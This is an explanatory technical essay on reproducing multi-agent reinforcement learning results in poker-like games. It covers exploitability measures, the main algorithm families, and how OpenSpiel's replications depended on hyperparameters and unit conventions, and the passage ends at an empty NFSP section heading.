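# Reproducibility of multi-agent reinforcement learning results in games: how hyperparameter sweeps and library defaults change reported performance

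## Games, exploitability and the algorithms being compared

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which two or more programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers usually test it on games, because the rules are exact and anyone with the code can run them again. A paper proposing a new algorithm normally includes a curve or table showing how well it learned to play poker, a dice game or a video game, and other researchers then try to beat that result. Reproducing the result means running the algorithm again, often with someone else's code, and getting a comparable figure. Some attempts do worse than the original and others do better, partly because of choices people make before training begins.

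A hyperparameter is one such choice. It is a setting that is not learned, such as the number of units in a neural network or the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. A seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator. Two runs with the same hyperparameters but different seeds are dealt different cards and can produce different policies. A library is a shared collection of code, usually with default hyperparameter values for each algorithm that apply when the user sets none.

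OpenSpiel is the shared library for games like poker. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) presented it in *OpenSpiel* as a framework with more than 20 games, about two dozen algorithms and tools for measuring results. They chose simple, readable reference code over fast, optimised code. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (Walton and Lisy, 2021) checked the library's algorithms against the papers that first proposed them. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms, using code mostly from OpenSpiel.

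### Games with hidden information

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Chess is one example, and both players see the whole board. In poker, some cards are hidden, which changes how to play well, because a player who always acts the same way with the same card reveals that card to the opponent.

Two toy versions of poker are common in this literature. In Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn proposed in 1950, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of three (jack, queen, king). The single betting round allows at most one bet, of one chip. A player facing that bet can call or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. Leduc poker uses six cards, three ranks in two suits, and has two betting rounds with a public card turned up between them. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two raises per round.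 A pair with the public card beats any other hand.

An information state is everything a player knows at a decision point: the player's own card, any public card and the betting so far. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Both deals belong to the same information state, so the player has to play the same way in both. A policy assigns action probabilities to every information state. Kuhn poker has only twelve information states, because each of the two players can face a decision at two points in the betting, with any of three cards. Leduc poker has 936.

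Games with simultaneous moves fit the same scheme. In the OpenSpiel paper, Lanctot and colleagues recast rock-paper-scissors as a turn-based game in which the first player writes a move on paper and lays it face down, then the second player moves without looking. The second player has a single information state that covers three possible situations, one for each move the first player could have written.

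### Best responses, NashConv and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent policy. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees the best possible worst-case payoff, which is why researchers in this field treat it as the target.

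Exact equilibria are out of reach for most learning programs, so the useful question is how far away a given pair of policies lies. Write $\pi$ for the pair, $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, and $\pi_i^b$ for a best response to the opponent's policy $\pi_{-i}$. Player $i$'s incentive to switch, and the two standard measures, are then

$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(\pi_i^b, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi), \qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1(\pi) + \delta_2(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{NashConv}(\pi).$$

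Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so lower is better. Exploitability is the average amount per game that a perfectly informed opponent would win, taking each seat half the time.

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Their expected payoff is 0. Against this mixture paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, which earns 0.25. Rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response. Each player could gain 0.25 by switching, which makes NashConv 0.5 and exploitability 0.25. If both always play rock, each could gain a full point with paper, and the figures are 2 and 1. At one third each, both are zero. (A player at one third each also wins nothing, on average, from an opponent who always plays rock. Exploitability measures how safe a policy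 is, and says little about how well it punishes weak play.)

Papers define exploitability differently. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, report the sum over players and note that other papers average it. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, also define it as a sum over players. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, use the term for one player's gain and plot NashConv. A reader who compares curves across these papers without checking the definitions can be wrong by a factor of two, regardless of any differences in training.

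### Why plain self-play can cycle

Self-play, in which an algorithm built for a single learner plays against itself, is the obvious way to train a game-playing program, but it can fail badly in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each of these policies has exploitability 1, the worst possible, although their average is the equilibrium.

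Smaller steps do not cure the problem. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails; one wins a point if the coins match, the other if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be each player's lean toward heads, from −1 (always tails) through 0 (even odds) to 1 (always heads). The first player's expected payoff is $xy$ and the second's is $-xy$. If each player climbs the slope of its own payoff with step size $\eta$, then

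$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x, \qquad \text{so} \quad x^2 + y^2 \;\text{ grows by the factor }\; 1 + \eta^2$$

at every step. The pair circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) and drifts slowly away from it. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, plotted the learning dynamics of several gradient methods in this game and found cycles, while the average of the policies over time converged. The trouble carries over to poker: Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that common reinforcement learning methods diverged in Leduc.

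The algorithms below handle the cycle in different ways. Some keep past policies and play an average or mixture of them. Others train against the worst-case opponent, or damp the cycling so that the current policy converges.

### The algorithm families

**Fictitious play** dates from 1951. On each iteration, every player computes a best response to the opponent's average policy, then adds that response to its own average. The averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In games with several moves, each past policy should be weighted at an information state by how often it would reach that state. Extensive-form fictitious play (XFP) computes these weights exactly by traversing the whole game tree, so it has almost nothing to tune.

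Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) replaces both steps with neural networks. One network learns action values from a memory of recent play and supplies an approximate best response. A second network, the average policy, learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses, which the program keeps in a separate memory that samples evenly from the whole history. In each game, the agent follows the best-response network with a small probability, called the anticipatory parameter, and the average network otherwise. Without this mixing, it would produce no best responses for the average network to imitate. In Leduc, Heinrich and Silver used an anticipatory parameter of 0.1. Progress stalled at 0.5, and learning diverged when they replaced the evenly sampled memory with a sliding window of recent play.

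**Double oracle** starts with a few policies per player and solves the small game restricted to them. Each player then adds a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and the process repeats. In the worst case, the players have to add every policy, as happens in rock-paper-scissors. Starting from rock alone, they add paper, and the solution of the small game becomes "always paper". They then add scissors, and the solution becomes playing each move with probability one third.

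*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains each new response by reinforcement learning and estimates the small game's payoffs by simulation. The user chooses the meta-solver, the rule that turns the payoff table into a mixture over policies. A rule that spreads weight evenly over past policies gives fictitious play, one that computes an equilibrium gives double oracle, and one that puts all the weight on the latest policy gives plain self-play.

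**Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR)** computes regrets separately at each information state. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always taking it there, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to that point. CFR sums these regrets over iterations and plays each action in proportion to its positive total. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players open with rock, the totals become 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, so both switch to paper. After two rounds of paper against paper, the totals are −2, 1 and 1, and the next policy splits evenly between paper and scissors. The average policy approaches equilibrium even though the current policy keeps changing, and its error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations. Tabular CFR stores every total in a table, which works for Kuhn and Leduc poker but is impractical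 for very large games.

Three variants replace the table with learned functions. Regression CFR (RCFR), from *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014), predicts regrets at all information states with one shared regressor. The original experiments used regression trees, but OpenSpiel uses a neural network, so a replication in OpenSpiel tests a somewhat different algorithm. Deep CFR, from Brown and colleagues, samples parts of the game tree, stores the regrets it computes, and retrains a value network from scratch on each iteration. At the end, it trains a separate policy network to learn the average strategy.

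Earlier methods that learn from single sampled games divide by the probability of reaching the sampled outcome, which is often tiny, so their estimates vary widely. ESCHER avoids this division by estimating regret from a value function that takes the full history as input, including hidden cards, and by sampling the learning player's moves from a fixed policy. McAleer and colleagues used uniformly random moves for that policy. Rudolph and colleagues object that random moves make it hard to cover the situations that matter, which is a reasonable concern in a game where most random play is bad.

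**Exploitability descent (ED)** computes best responses as fictitious play does, but then moves each player's policy one gradient step against its worst-case opponent. The policies themselves improve, so ED does not need to average them. Every iteration requires an exact best response, which takes a pass over the whole game. After an error in an earlier theorem came to light, Lockhart and colleagues withdrew their claim of guaranteed convergence for the version that uses ordinary action values, but kept it for the version that uses CFR's weighted values.

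**Policy gradient methods** adjust a policy network directly, raising the probability of actions that do better than the policy's current average at that information state. An action's advantage is how much better it does than that average. A second network, the critic, estimates the values. Srinivasan and colleagues proposed three versions for games. Q-based policy gradient (QPG) sums over every available action instead of only the one played. Regret matching policy gradient (RMPG) does the same but counts only positive advantages. Regret policy gradient (RPG) reduces the sum of the positive advantages toward zero.

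Neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD) changes the usual policy gradient so that the policy can shift faster towards actions it rarely plays. A policy network outputs a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual gradient multiplies each score's change by the action's current probability. The score of an action with probability 0.001 therefore changes a thousand times more slowly than it would without that factor, even if the action has just become the best one. NeuRD removes the factor. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) proves that, in its tabular form with a single decision, the method is identical to Hedge, a classic algorithm for minimising regret.

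PPO (proximal policy optimization) and PPG (phasic policy gradient) were developed for general reinforcement learning and use no game theory. PPO clips its objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value. It also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, weighted by the entropy coefficient. PPG alternates PPO-style updates with an auxiliary phase that trains the value estimates further while keeping the policy roughly unchanged.

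Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) has a similar shape and a game-theoretic pedigree. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, reported that it rivals CFR in tabular settings as an ordinary self-play learner. At each information state the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\, q(A) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t),$$

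where $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$ and KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The second term pulls the policy toward a reference policy $\rho$, the magnet; the third keeps it close to the previous policy. With a uniform magnet the pull acts as an entropy bonus, much like PPO's.

In matching pennies, adding a pull of strength $\alpha$ toward even odds changes the growth factor from $1 + \eta^2$ to $(1 - \eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2$, which is below one for small enough steps, so play spirals inward. In most games, though, the equilibrium is not uniform, and the pull keeps play away from it. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that MMD with a fixed magnet settles at a quantal response equilibrium, in which players still put some weight on inferior actions, so its exploitability never reaches zero.

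R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics) is the method behind DeepNash, the Stratego program presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It puts the penalty into the reward by subtracting an amount from a player's reward for deviating from a reference policy and adding the same amount to the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum. The algorithm periodically replaces the reference with a more recent policy, which lets the solution move toward a true equilibrium.

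### What each algorithm leaves to the user

The table lists the main settings that Walton and Lisy or Rudolph and colleagues varied or recorded. Every neural method needs a network size, but the table lists it only where a study varied it.

| Algorithm | Main settings |
|---|---|
| XFP, tabular CFR | number of iterations |
| NFSP | anticipatory parameter, sizes of the two memories, a learning rate for each network, exploration schedule, batch sizes |
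| PSRO | training episodes per new response, simulated games per payoff entry, meta-solver, settings of the learner that trains each response |
| RCFR | learning rate, batch size, training epochs |
| Deep CFR | layers and units, tree traversals per iteration, gradient steps |
| ESCHER | traversals for regrets and for values, training steps for three networks, batch sizes, learning rate |
| ED | initial learning rate, layers and units, weight penalty |
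| QPG, RPG, RMPG | learning rates for policy and critic, critic updates per policy update, entropy cost, layers and units, batch size |
| NeuRD | step size, layers and units, threshold on the action scores |
| PPO | learning rate, steps per batch, passes over each batch, clipping range, entropy coefficient |
| PPG | as PPO, plus length of each phase and strength of the hold on the policy |
| MMD | as PPO, plus weight of the pull toward the previous policy |
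| R-NaD | learning rate, batch size, strength of the reward penalty, schedule for replacing the reference |

Several of the specialised methods are harder to tune because they contain an ordinary reinforcement learner with its own settings. Of the eight PSRO settings that Rudolph and colleagues varied, six belong to the Q-learner that trains the responses and two to the double-oracle procedure around it. A poor PSRO result may therefore come from a badly tuned Q-learner rather than a flaw in the game-theoretic part of the method.

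## What counts as reproducing a result

Machine learning researchers disagree on what "reproducible" and "replicable" mean. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, calls a result reproducible when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and replicable when a different team obtains it with a different one. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) treats rewriting the code from scratch as a test of replicability, while *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which describes a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, treats it as a test of whether a result is "robust". Some definitions also depend on whether the second team has the original data. This condition is hard to apply to games, because a program that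 learns by playing generates its own data.

A simple way to classify reproductions is by what the second team does. The team may re-run the released code, re-implement the algorithm from the paper, re-tune its hyperparameters, or re-test it on games the original paper did not use.

### Four ways to repeat an experiment

Re-running released code is the test that takes the least work. The same seeds should give exactly the original numbers, and new seeds should give statistically similar ones. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) calls these technical and statistical replicability. Agreement shows that the released code and settings produce the published figure, but the figure could still be wrong because the second team inherits any mistakes in the code, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) also notes. For example, Walton and Lisy found a small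 bug in OpenSpiel's example code for exploitability descent, and anyone who had only re-run that script would have repeated it.

When a re-run disagrees with the published result, a setting may be missing or wrong in the paper. Walton and Lisy's text gives the starting exploration rate for NFSP as 0.6, although they searched only 0.06 and 0.24 and their settings table lists 0.06. For RCFR, the text gives a batch size of 200 and 100 training epochs, while the table gives a batch size of 100 and 200 epochs. Someone working from the text alone would train a slightly different program.

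Different random seeds may also explain why a result fails to reproduce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the policy gradient method TRPO ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will show larger gaps than others, so I would read this as an example of what can happen rather than a typical gap.

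Re-implementing from the paper is a stronger test, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. It is also slow. Edward Raff tried it on 255 papers. According to *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), he counted a paper as independently reproducible if a fresh implementation gave a statistically similar outcome. Agreement suggests that the published description was complete enough to work from. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either team may have a bug or the paper may have left something out. Henderson and colleagues ran three existing implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. On the running robot, their average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementation that scored 205 had the highest score on a hopping robot, at 2,828.

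Sometimes a team can at least list possible reasons why its results differ from published ones. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), which introduced an algorithm called ARMAC, used a sampled form of regression CFR as a baseline and got results that differed significantly from those another team had published for a closely related method. The other team had used poker-specific input features and a far larger network. It had also trained on 512,000 examples for every 44,288 in the ARMAC experiments, and had weighted the CFR iterations and computed the average strategy differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the paper does not separate their effects.

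Re-tuning keeps the algorithm and searches for better settings. A successful search shows that some configuration reaches the published figure, but a large enough search may find one even if the original settings do not work. If the search fails, a working configuration may still exist. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their own sweep may have missed good settings for NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER or R-NaD that are too far from the defaults.

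Re-testing on new games shows how far a conclusion extends, but a failure there does not contradict the original paper. The papers that introduced NFSP and PSRO reported exact exploitability only for Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. The five games in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison have between 6 and 27 million each. NFSP's weak results on those games do not show that its Leduc result was wrong.

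### Final numbers, curves and rankings

A replication can aim to match a final number, a whole learning curve or a ranking of several algorithms, and it can match one of these without matching another. Suppose a paper reports an exploitability of 0.10 for algorithm A and 0.12 for algorithm B. A second team that gets 0.11 and 0.10 comes close to both numbers but reverses the ranking. If the team instead gets 0.20 and 0.24, it keeps the ranking but doubles both numbers, and it should check whether it is using the same units as the paper.

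In Walton and Lisy's policy gradient experiments in Kuhn poker, exploitability after 10 million iterations was comparable to the original study's. However, the learning curves did not follow the published ones, and RMPG, which had trailed the other methods in the original, did relatively better. Whether that counts as a reproduction depends on what the reader wanted from the original. Comparable exploitability is enough for a reader who needs a good Kuhn player, but not for one who concluded from the original that RMPG is the weaker choice.

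Whether a result counts as reproduced also depends on how closely it must match the original. Walton and Lisy write in a single paragraph that their NeuRD results "do not quite match" the original paper and that OpenSpiel's implementation "matches the original work closely". Both can be fair descriptions of the same plot because Walton and Lisy set no tolerance. The spread between seeds in the original experiment would be a natural tolerance, when it is reported.

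### "Match or exceed"

Walton and Lisy aimed for performance "matching or exceeding" the published figures. This was a sensible rule for checking whether OpenSpiel's implementations worked, since a broken implementation will usually do worse than the original. But if a paper reported 0.10, a program that reaches 0.05 has not reproduced that number, and neither has one that reaches 0.20. Their summary, that most of the algorithms matched or exceeded the best reported performance, counts two different outcomes together.

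A reproduction can beat the original result because of a larger network, longer training, a lucky pick from many noisy runs, or a measurement error. Often, though, the simplest explanation is that the original experiments involved too little tuning. This matters most when the algorithm served as a baseline. Suppose a paper reports 0.08 for its new method and 0.12 for an older one, where lower is better, and a later team tunes the older method down to 0.07. The older method passes the match-or-exceed test, but the results no longer support the paper's claim that the new method is better, at least until someone tunes the new method equally hard.

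Rudolph and colleagues suspect that something like this happened to PPO and similar methods in games with hidden information. Tuning takes a lot of compute, authors have little incentive to report strong results for competing methods, and many researchers already believed that such methods could not work there. Henderson and colleagues recommend that baselines should at least match their originally reported performance. This helps against careless baselines, but it doesn't detect weaknesses in the original result.

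### Gaps that come from measurement alone

Authors often publish a plot without the numbers behind it. Where there was no table to copy, Walton and Lisy recovered their target values by tracing the published curves with WebPlotDigitizer, a tool that turns points on an image into coordinates. The error this adds depends on the axis. On a plot 200 pixels tall with a linear axis from 0 to 1, one pixel is 0.005, which is 1% of an exploitability of 0.5 and 50% of an exploitability of 0.01. On a plot of the same height with a logarithmic axis from 0.01 to 1, one pixel is about 2.3% of the value everywhere. Most of the original papers used logarithmic axes. For the rest, Walton and Lisy warn that small tracing errors may look exaggerated, and the effect is largest at the low end of the curve, where the best algorithms finish.

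Differences in units can cause larger errors. NashConv is twice exploitability, which is easy to miss. *StratFormer* (2026) has to halve the NashConv figure that OpenSpiel reports to get exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues halve NashConv in their main definition of exploitability, but the appendix formula for how their software computes it leaves out the half. A win in their board games is worth 1, so a policy that always loses to its best response has an exploitability of 1 if halved and 2 if not. Many of their PSRO runs finish at exactly 1, so the published figures must already be halved.

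Poker adds another scale, because professional results are usually reported in milli-big-blinds per hand, or thousandths of the larger forced bet that opens a hand. Kuhn and Leduc poker have no big blind, and *Student of Games* (2021) uses a thousandth of a chip as the unit for both. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* does the same for Leduc. A Leduc policy that loses 0.06 chips per hand to a best response could therefore be reported as 0.06, 0.12, 60 or 120.

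These conversions can change a conclusion. The best ARMAC run in Leduc reached a NashConv of 0.18, which is 0.09 when halved. Heinrich and Silver reported an exploitability of 0.06 for the older NFSP algorithm, but it is unclear whether that figure also needs halving. They define exploitability as the *average* payoff of a best response, which is already halved. But they also say that an exploitability of 2δ yields at least a δ-Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than δ, and that can hold only if exploitability is the full sum. NFSP's advantage is therefore a factor of 1.5 under the first definition and a factor of three under the second.

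### When the target itself is unclear

OpenSpiel's version of RCFR replaces the original regression trees with a neural network. It still counts as RCFR because the original paper allows any regressor that minimises squared error, and its theoretical guarantee depends only on how accurately the regressor predicts regrets. But the published numbers come from trees of four sizes, between 22% and 96% of the size of a full strategy. The three smaller trees each reached a plateau, which was higher for smaller trees. The point of the experiment was that a learned regressor finds better strategies than hand-made groupings of similar cards when both have the same resources.

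Walton and Lisy's network beat the original RCFR in Leduc, but it has 160,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and the game has only 672 sequences of play by the original paper's count. The replication is therefore good evidence that regret regression works with neural networks, but it has little bearing on the claim about performing better with a smaller model.

The NFSP algorithm is clear enough, but a reproduction could target at least three published Leduc results. Heinrich and Silver got their 0.06 with settings they calibrated by hand on a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The OpenSpiel paper has its own NFSP curve. The ARMAC paper used four layers of 128 units and searched 36 configurations with three seeds each, to make NFSP a fair baseline. Walton and Lisy started from the ARMAC settings and matched the ARMAC paper's NFSP curve very closely. They therefore reproduced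 another team's re-tuning from 2020, and whether the 0.06 from 2016 can be reproduced is a separate question.

Even the result that matches ARMAC's curve came from a different setup. The ARMAC experiments used the Adam optimiser and updated the networks every 64 steps, while Walton and Lisy's settings table lists plain gradient descent and an update every 128 steps. It is mildly reassuring about NFSP that both versions reached similar results.

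### Checking new code before using it

If a team ports an algorithm, re-tunes it and tries it on new games all at once, a bad score could come from any of the three steps. The usual safeguard is to run the new code first on a problem with a known answer. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games written for the numerical library JAX, first confirms that its tabular CFR finds near-optimal strategies in games that others have already solved, which tests both the game code and the algorithm. Its Deep CFR nearly converged on Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but struggled with Leduc, so success on the smallest game guarantees little about the next larger one. Walton and Lisy suggest running CFR and fictitious play first whenever someone adds a game to OpenSpiel, because they behave predictably.

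The tool that measures performance also needs to be checked against published results. The ARMAC experiments on full-size poker used local best response, a program that searches for weaknesses in a policy. The team first ran it against an opponent that plays at random and confirmed that its winnings agreed with the published ones.

Rudolph and colleagues ported NFSP from the neural network library TensorFlow to PyTorch, extended PPO and PPG to two players, and built MMD by adding a term to their PPO code. For NFSP, they compared the exploitability of the original and the port on Leduc, using two seeds. For MMD, they compared their results with published values of approximate exploitability, which is estimated by training an opponent against the frozen policy. After 10 million steps, their version scored about 0.14 on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks, and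 0.20 on abrupt dark hex, a hidden-move version of the board game Hex. Sokota and colleagues had reported 0.15 and 0.20, each with an error of 0.01. For R-NaD and ESCHER, Rudolph and colleagues converted only the trained networks, and confirmed that the R-NaD outputs and the ESCHER weights did not change.

These checks would catch a serious mistake, but they could miss a fault that appears only at scale, because Leduc is thousands of times smaller than the games that followed. Two seeds are also few, given what Henderson and colleagues found with five. The MMD result is also decent evidence that the PPO code it builds on works. PPG and PSRO had no comparable test, even though Rudolph and colleagues had replaced the Q-learner inside PSRO with OpenSpiel's PyTorch version. PSRO then did badly in most of the five games, and comparing a Leduc run with its published curve would have helped to show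 whether the replacement contributed.

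## The OpenSpiel replications, algorithm by algorithm

Walton and Lisy, at the Czech Technical University, finished their report in March 2021 using OpenSpiel 0.2.0. The library's example settings mostly suit Kuhn poker, but the algorithms' original papers often report results on Leduc poker or larger games, so users who ran an example often had no published result to compare it with. For each algorithm, they picked a published curve and looked for settings that would reach it. Where suggested settings fell short, they searched with Hyperband, which starts many configurations and stops the weak ones early. They published the settings, scripts and a ready-made software image online.

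For four algorithms, they took the target curve from a later paper rather than the one that introduced the method. The CFR target is the one Lanctot and colleagues published for OpenSpiel itself. The NFSP target is the baseline in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*. For Deep CFR they used Steinberger's *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), and for PSRO they used *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), which compares rules for mixing PSRO's policies. They tested the other neural methods (RCFR, exploitability descent, the policy gradient family and NeuRD) against the original papers, and only RCFR passed without qualification.

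| Algorithm | Game | Target | What Walton and Lisy swept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular CFR | Leduc | curve from Lanctot and colleagues | nothing | reproduced with example settings |
| XFP | poker | curve from the 2015 paper that introduced it | nothing | reproduced with example settings |
| RCFR | Leduc | curve from *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* | learning rate (3 values) | better than the target |
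| Deep CFR | Leduc, judging by the settings | curve from Steinberger | layers, units, traversals | slightly better than the target |
| ED, tabular | Kuhn, Leduc, Goofspiel | curves from Lockhart and colleagues | initial learning rate | close match in Kuhn, converges in the others |
| ED, neural | Kuhn | curve from Lockhart and colleagues | initial learning rate, layers, units, weight penalty | close match |
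| ED, neural | Leduc, Goofspiel | 0.08 in Leduc after 100,000 iterations | same as in Kuhn | not reproduced |
| NFSP | Leduc | NFSP curve from *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* | starting exploration rate, two learning rates, target network refresh | very close match |
| PSRO, four meta-solvers | Kuhn or Leduc | curves from *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* | sweeps suggested by the target paper | follows the targets, but not for each meta-solver |
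| QPG, RPG, RMPG | Kuhn | curve from Srinivasan and colleagues | two learning rates, layers, units, entropy cost, batch size, critic updates | similar final level, different curves, RMPG relatively better |
| NeuRD | Leduc | curve from *Neural Replicator Dynamics* | layers, units, step size, score threshold | far better than the defaults; unclear whether it reaches the target |

### CFR, fictitious play and RCFR

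CFR and XFP needed no tuning. Both traverse the whole game tree without randomness, so two correct implementations should produce almost the same curve, with any difference coming from details such as whether the players update together or in turn. The XFP result is a real check because its target came from an independent publication. The CFR result shows that the library still behaved as it did in 2019, but it is weaker evidence because OpenSpiel produced both curves.

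Replicating RCFR took more work. In the original experiment, which ran for 100,000 iterations in Leduc, the largest regression tree performed about as well as exact CFR throughout. A tree about two-thirds the size of a full strategy produced a strategy one-sixteenth as exploitable as one from a hand-made card grouping of similar size. The paper shows exploitability only in plots, so there was no exact figure to reproduce.

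The neural version in OpenSpiel, with two hidden layers of 400 units, did worse than the best of the trees in Leduc. Walton and Lisy first used the batch size and number of training epochs from the example code and roughly reproduced the OpenSpiel curve. They then tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and at 0.001 the network outperformed the original trees. This is the study's clearest case of one setting making the difference between a failed and a successful reproduction. Since 0.001 was the smallest rate they tried, a smaller one might do better still.

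This success is odd because the best original curve, from the largest tree, matched exact CFR. A network that beats that curve after the same number of iterations has therefore also beaten exact CFR. This is possible because a network can generalize from one information state to similar ones, and Lockhart and colleagues saw neural ED beat every tabular method they ran in two of their four games. But a mistake in converting units would look much the same, since the original plots are in thousandths of a chip. Without final numbers from Walton and Lisy, a reader can't tell whether the cause is generalization or a unit error.

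### Deep CFR

Brown and colleagues introduced Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a two-round poker game with more than a billion information states. Their network had 98,948 parameters and reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 for NFSP. Walton and Lisy instead tried to replicate a much smaller experiment in Leduc poker, whose results Steinberger had averaged over five runs.

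Steinberger's paper proposes a variant of Deep CFR that skips the final policy network. Instead, it keeps every value network from training and plays a randomly chosen one in each game, favoring later ones. In Leduc, the variant was less exploitable than ordinary Deep CFR. Walton and Lisy do not make clear which of the two curves they traced. Their caption credits the target to Brown and colleagues, whose Deep CFR experiments used flop and limit hold'em rather than Leduc.

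The settings are also confusing. Walton and Lisy describe a search over three to five layers, 64 to 256 units, and 15,000, 30,000 or 100,000 tree traversals per iteration. Their appendix lists 1,500 traversals, which is not one of the options. Every other size in the appendix matches Steinberger's Leduc settings:

- three layers of 64 units
- 750 gradient steps for each value network and 5,000 for the policy network
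- batches of 2,048 examples
- memories of one million entries

The plotted run therefore probably used Steinberger's configuration, and "15k" may be a slip for 1.5k. The flop hold'em experiments by Brown and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Using fewer traversals slowed convergence but left the final exploitability unchanged, while using fewer gradient steps raised the final exploitability without changing the speed of convergence.

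The one real difference left from Steinberger is how the value networks are initialized. Steinberger trained the first ones from random weights and started each later one from the same player's previous network. Walton and Lisy started from random weights every time, as Brown and colleagues had done. In flop hold'em, Brown and colleagues found that fine-tuning one network throughout left exploitability about 50% higher than retraining from scratch. This choice alone could explain OpenSpiel's small advantage over the target, but Walton and Lisy did not test it.

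### Exploitability descent

Lockhart and colleagues tested exploitability descent on Kuhn, Leduc, Liar's Dice (a bluffing game with hidden dice) and Goofspiel (a card game with simultaneous bids). In Leduc, the neural version reached 0.08 after 100,000 iterations. They note that NFSP needs about a million iterations to reach that level, although NFSP has the harder task because it must learn its best responses from sampled games.

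Walton and Lisy searched nearly the same settings: learning rates in powers of two, one to five layers, 64 to 256 units, and a range of penalties on large weights. In Kuhn poker, both the tabular and neural versions closely matched the original. The best network had three layers of 256 units and a weight penalty of 0.001. That penalty is ten times the largest value they say they searched, so either the range or the best penalty is misreported.

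The Kuhn match is good evidence that OpenSpiel implements the update rule correctly, but weak evidence about anything else. A complete Kuhn policy takes only twelve numbers, one probability for each information state, while the winning network has more than 131,000 weights between its hidden layers. The network can practically store the policy as a table, so Kuhn does not test whether a network can generalise.

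In Leduc and Goofspiel, the tabular version converged as expected, but the neural version behaved inconsistently and sometimes did not improve. Walton and Lisy repeated the whole parameter search for each game without success. They do not mention Liar's Dice.

They suggest taking several gradient steps for each best response, but left this experiment for future work. The idea is reasonable because after a single step the network has barely adapted to its worst-case opponent before that opponent changes. However, the number of steps can't explain why the two studies disagree, since Lockhart and colleagues took one gradient step per best response and still reached 0.08. More steps might make training steadier, but something else must have differed between the studies.

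Several other causes are plausible, though Walton and Lisy tested none of them. One is the learning-rate schedule, since Walton and Lisy list a starting rate of 1 and a scale of 0.01 in their appendix but don't say which games these apply to. Another is selection, since Lockhart and colleagues plotted the best values from their sweep for each game and described the neural runs as more erratic than the tabular ones. A large sweep of an erratic method will turn up some good runs that a second team may not find. The type of action value could matter too. Lockhart and colleagues saw some early runs stall with ordinary action values and reported their tabular results with CFR's weighted values instead.

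### NFSP

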